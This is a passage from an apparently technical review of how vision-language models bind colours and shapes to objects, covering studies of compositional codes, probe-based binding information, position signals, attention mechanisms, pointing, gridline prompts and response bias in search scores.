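Haputhanthri and colleagues tested directly whether models use compositional codes. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters, drawn from four letters in four colours at 81 positions, and averaged the model's internal representations for each of the 16 letter-colour combinations. In a compositional code, a red L should be moderately similar to a red T and to a green L, but not to a green T. In a conjunctive code, a red L should be similar only to itself.

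The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. Both patterns treat each combination as identical to itself, and if the comparison includes those cases, a perfectly compositional code would also correlate at about 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so this figure is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 also matched the compositional pattern better, though Gemma's correlation with it was only 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the conjunctive pattern.

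A compositional code causes errors only if the model loses track of which features belong together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, devised a way to measure how much of this information a network retains. Suppose an observer knows that a scene contains two objects and that red, blue, square and circle are all present, each once. Two scenes are possible, so the observer lacks one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In general, the binding information in a representation Z is

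I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here O specifies which of the possible objects are in the scene, H(O) is the uncertainty about O before examining the representation Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Huang and colleagues estimated H(O | Z) by training small networks, called probes, to identify the objects from Z.

They applied this to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, using images of 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Identifying the objects required 39.9 bits of information. The single token that summarises the whole image contained 19.4 bits (48.5 per cent), while the tokens for the separate image patches together contained 36.8 bits (92.2 per cent).

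The token for an image patch describes the colour and shape at one place, and their shared location keeps them together. A summary of the whole image has to combine all the places, so it can lose the binding between each colour and its shape. Many vision-language models pass the patch tokens to the language model, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that the vision encoder lost the binding.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, doesn't use all the information in its image representations. When it had to choose between a correct caption and one with the colours or other attributes of two objects swapped, it was right only 50 to 56 per cent of the time. Yet a simple probe on the image representation identified the attribute of a given object 95 to 99 per cent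 of the time. Knowing which two attributes were present, but not which object had which, would give only 50 per cent accuracy, so the representation clearly contains information about which attribute belongs to which object. Applying a single linear transformation to the caption representations improved the matching, without any change to the rest of CLIP.

CLIP's image summary did well with two objects, whereas DINOv2's retained less than half the binding information with 18. The models and tests differ, but a summary can probably hold only a few bindings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that neither probe shows what a network uses when it answers a question.

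When an object covers several patches, location alone is not enough, because the network also has to represent which patches belong together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that vision transformers, especially DINOv2, learn to do this during training, but does not establish that it helps them with other tasks. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal linking two patches of the same object fades as the distance between them grows, so it is weaker for large objects. The signal also separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes, which is another reason models can confuse similar objects.

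### Finding features by position

The strongest evidence that shared features cause errors comes from changing a model's internal states. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of several objects and asked it to complete a caption that described all but one of them. In the model's middle layers, the internal state indicated the position of the object missing from the caption. The object's colour and shape became clear only in later layers. The model apparently computed the object's position first and then used it to retrieve the features there.

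Assouel and colleagues tested whether the model retrieves an object's features by its position. They asked for the colour of a particular shape among four objects, and swapped the model's internal signals for the positions of that object and another without changing the image. If the model retrieves features by position, it should then name the other object's colour. It did so 93 to 99 per cent of the time when they made the swap in the layers that retrieve features.

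They then compared scenes whose objects had mostly distinct features with scenes built from only a few colours and shapes. The position signals were weaker when the objects shared more features. Replacing the weak signal with an average one from the more distinct scenes improved the model's accuracy at describing the missing object:

| Objects in the scene | Mostly distinct features | Many shared features | Many shared features, signal replaced |
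|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the loss, so weak position signals are one cause of the errors. Something else must cause the other half, and Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the signals.

The process resembles the way attention uses the master map in feature integration theory. But the experiments covered only one fairly small model. Claude Opus 4.8 found conjunction targets among 32 letters with almost no written reasoning. Outside researchers can't examine its internal states to see whether it has stronger position signals or solves the problem another way.

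### Attention in a transformer

The parts of a transformer that retrieve these features are called attention heads, but their "attention" is a different operation from Treisman's. From each token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all of which are lists of numbers. It then replaces the information at token i with a weighted average of the values of all the tokens:

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) × v(j)

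w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

The first sum runs over every token j and the second over every token m, and d is the length of the query. The dot product q·k is large when one token's query matches another's key. If there were only two tokens, with scaled dot products of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

In a vision transformer, each patch takes a weighted average over all patches, and every patch does so at the same time. With 256 patches, each head computes 65,536 weights. None of them is exactly zero, so some information from every patch enters each average. In Treisman's theory, attention selects one region at a time, excludes features from elsewhere, and then moves on. It also joins features that were on separate maps, whereas a patch token already contains both colour and shape.

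*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. A standard vision transformer instead processes every patch, whatever the task. In a common design, it also finishes processing the image before the language model combines the result with the question, so a question that specifies a red target can't affect how the vision transformer represents the red items.

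*Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) makes the stronger claim that self-attention is closer to the grouping Gestalt psychologists described than to attention. The weights depend on how well tokens match, so self-attention tends to make similar patches more alike. In tests of five families of vision transformer, the attention modules grouped shapes by features such as colour but did badly at picking out an item that differed from all the rest, generally giving more weight to the distractors or the background.

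Grouping by similarity could encourage confusion between objects that share a colour, though these tests did not examine binding errors. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that early layers in many models attend more to similar tokens, but they also point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can provide useful context.

A transformer can behave serially when it generates text. Each new word produces new queries, so the attention weights on the image can change from one word to the next.

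### Pointing to one object at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied this in Molmo-7B, a model trained to write the coordinates of objects as it counts them. Nobody trained its attention weights directly, but they concentrated on one object at a time, near the coordinates the model was writing. When the researchers replaced the weights for one object with those for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A small set of attention heads, mostly in one layer, produced this effect.

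Molmo also tracked its progress. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between, but when they moved it back to one it had already counted, it didn't restart from that point. This scan is more orderly than most human searches, in which people seem to remember only the last few items they rejected.

Learning to point also reduced interference from distractors. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL gave more weight to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. According to Guided Search, people also direct attention to items that share the target's features, so this weighting alone isn't a fault. After training, the model gave much more weight to the target and much less to the distractors.

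Pointing also helped with counting. After training on scenes of at most 10 objects, a copy of the model that pointed to each object before answering still did well with 11 to 15 objects, while a copy that answered immediately had zero accuracy. Campbell and colleagues had predicted that extra training might remove binding errors only by replacing compositional codes with ones that generalise badly. The second copy's result fits that prediction, but that copy could equally have learned a shortcut without changing its codes.

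Haputhanthri and colleagues tried replacing the coordinates with dots, and putting the coordinates after each object's description instead of before it. Neither worked as well as writing an object's position immediately before its colour and shape, so the benefit did not come from a longer answer alone. Feature integration theory says that people follow the same order, selecting a place and then retrieving its features. However, the training relied on computer-generated examples for each task, and both copies of the model struggled to count objects in photographs.

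### Dividing up the image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, encouraged a serial scan without any training. They drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four strips and told the model to scan them in order. The table shows the average results for flat scenes before and after this change:

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
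|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction search (score from 0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting (correct) | 12% → 39% | 9% → 11% | 6% → 19% | 6% → 41% |
| Scene description (errors, lower is better) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Spatial relations (correct) | 43% → 53% | 34% → 36% | 30% → 28% | 49% → 50% |

Adding lines to the image helped most with search and counting, but it made Llama 4 worse at describing scenes. In all four tasks, asking GPT-4o to think step by step without the lines helped less than adding them.

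Whether the lines work by making the model scan in order is less certain. In a separate comparison, removing the numbers from the strips cut GPT-4o's counting accuracy from 32 to 19 per cent, close to the 17 per cent it scored without lines. Its search score barely changed, and vertical lines worked slightly better for search than horizontal ones. Order seems to matter for counting, where the model has to avoid counting an object twice, but in search the lines may serve only as landmarks.

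In a test of visual analogies, Campbell and colleagues showed each pair of objects in a separate image instead of putting all the pairs in one. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 91 to 99 per cent on the analogies and from 80 to 91 per cent on identifying the relation within a pair. Separate images prevent features from mixing across pairs, but each image also has fewer objects to describe.

Budny and colleagues propose that models lack a serial process that works on the image itself rather than in words. Besides the tasks on geometric concepts, they found that models became less accurate as people became slower at counting (correlation −0.97) and at judging rotated shapes (−0.88). The rotation task showed only two shapes and didn't require matching colours to them, so its result is evidence of a general difficulty with tasks that take people several steps, not of a specific difficulty with binding.

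In their tests of possible remedies, a model trained to reason in words counted separate shapes of different colours almost perfectly, presumably because it could refer to each one by its colour. It did not improve significantly when the shapes overlapped. A model that could crop the image counted separate shapes perfectly but also showed no improvement on overlapping ones. Both remedies work only if the model can single out an object, either by naming it or by drawing a box around it.

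### Resolution, training data and response bias

Poor resolution is another possible cause of the errors. When Huang and colleagues raised the resolution of CLIP's input from 224 to 336 pixels, the share of binding information, after allowing for what the features alone reveal, rose from 47.7 to 56.4 per cent for coloured shapes, but only from 68.1 to 68.5 per cent for rendered objects. Resolution therefore matters for some images, but it can't easily explain Assouel and colleagues' results. Their objects were the same size and in the same grid whether the scene had distinct or shared features, and changing an internal signal improved accuracy without adding detail to the image.

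Training data can make a model seem better or worse at binding than it is. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested six models on 500 questions about parts and wholes, such as whether a man is wearing trousers or the trousers are wearing the man. When a plain grey image replaced the photograph, the models still answered 66 to 95 per cent correctly. Success on such questions is weak evidence of binding, because ordinary knowledge of language is enough to answer them. Coloured letters avoid this problem because a green L is no more plausible than a red one.

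Failures caused by a lack of suitable training can also look like limits of the architecture. Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on about 2,000 questions with carefully chosen wrong answers, and its accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations rose from 62.8 to 85.9 per cent. Training on other types of question raised it only to 66.1. Evidently, not all of the original failures came from a fixed inability to bind objects to places. But LLaVA-1.5 gained only about 3 points on the same test, and LLaVA-NeXT improved by at most about 3 points at judging whether statements about spatial relations were true or false.

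Response bias is a serious concern for Izadi and colleagues' search results. They noticed that weaker models tended to answer that the target was absent, so they scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy with a target present (P) and absent (A), which is 2PA / (P + A). This score penalises a model that always gives the same answer, but it doesn't separate sensitivity from bias.

Suppose a model finds 32 per cent of the targets and wrongly reports one in 2.5 per cent of the displays without a target. Its score is 0.48, the same as GPT-4o's average without the lines, and its d′ is about 1.5. If it answered "present" more often, with the same d′, it could be right 77 per cent of the time on both kinds of display. That would raise its score to 0.77, above the 0.73 GPT-4o achieved with the lines. The lines might therefore have made GPT-4o more likely to report a target without helping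 it bind colour to shape.
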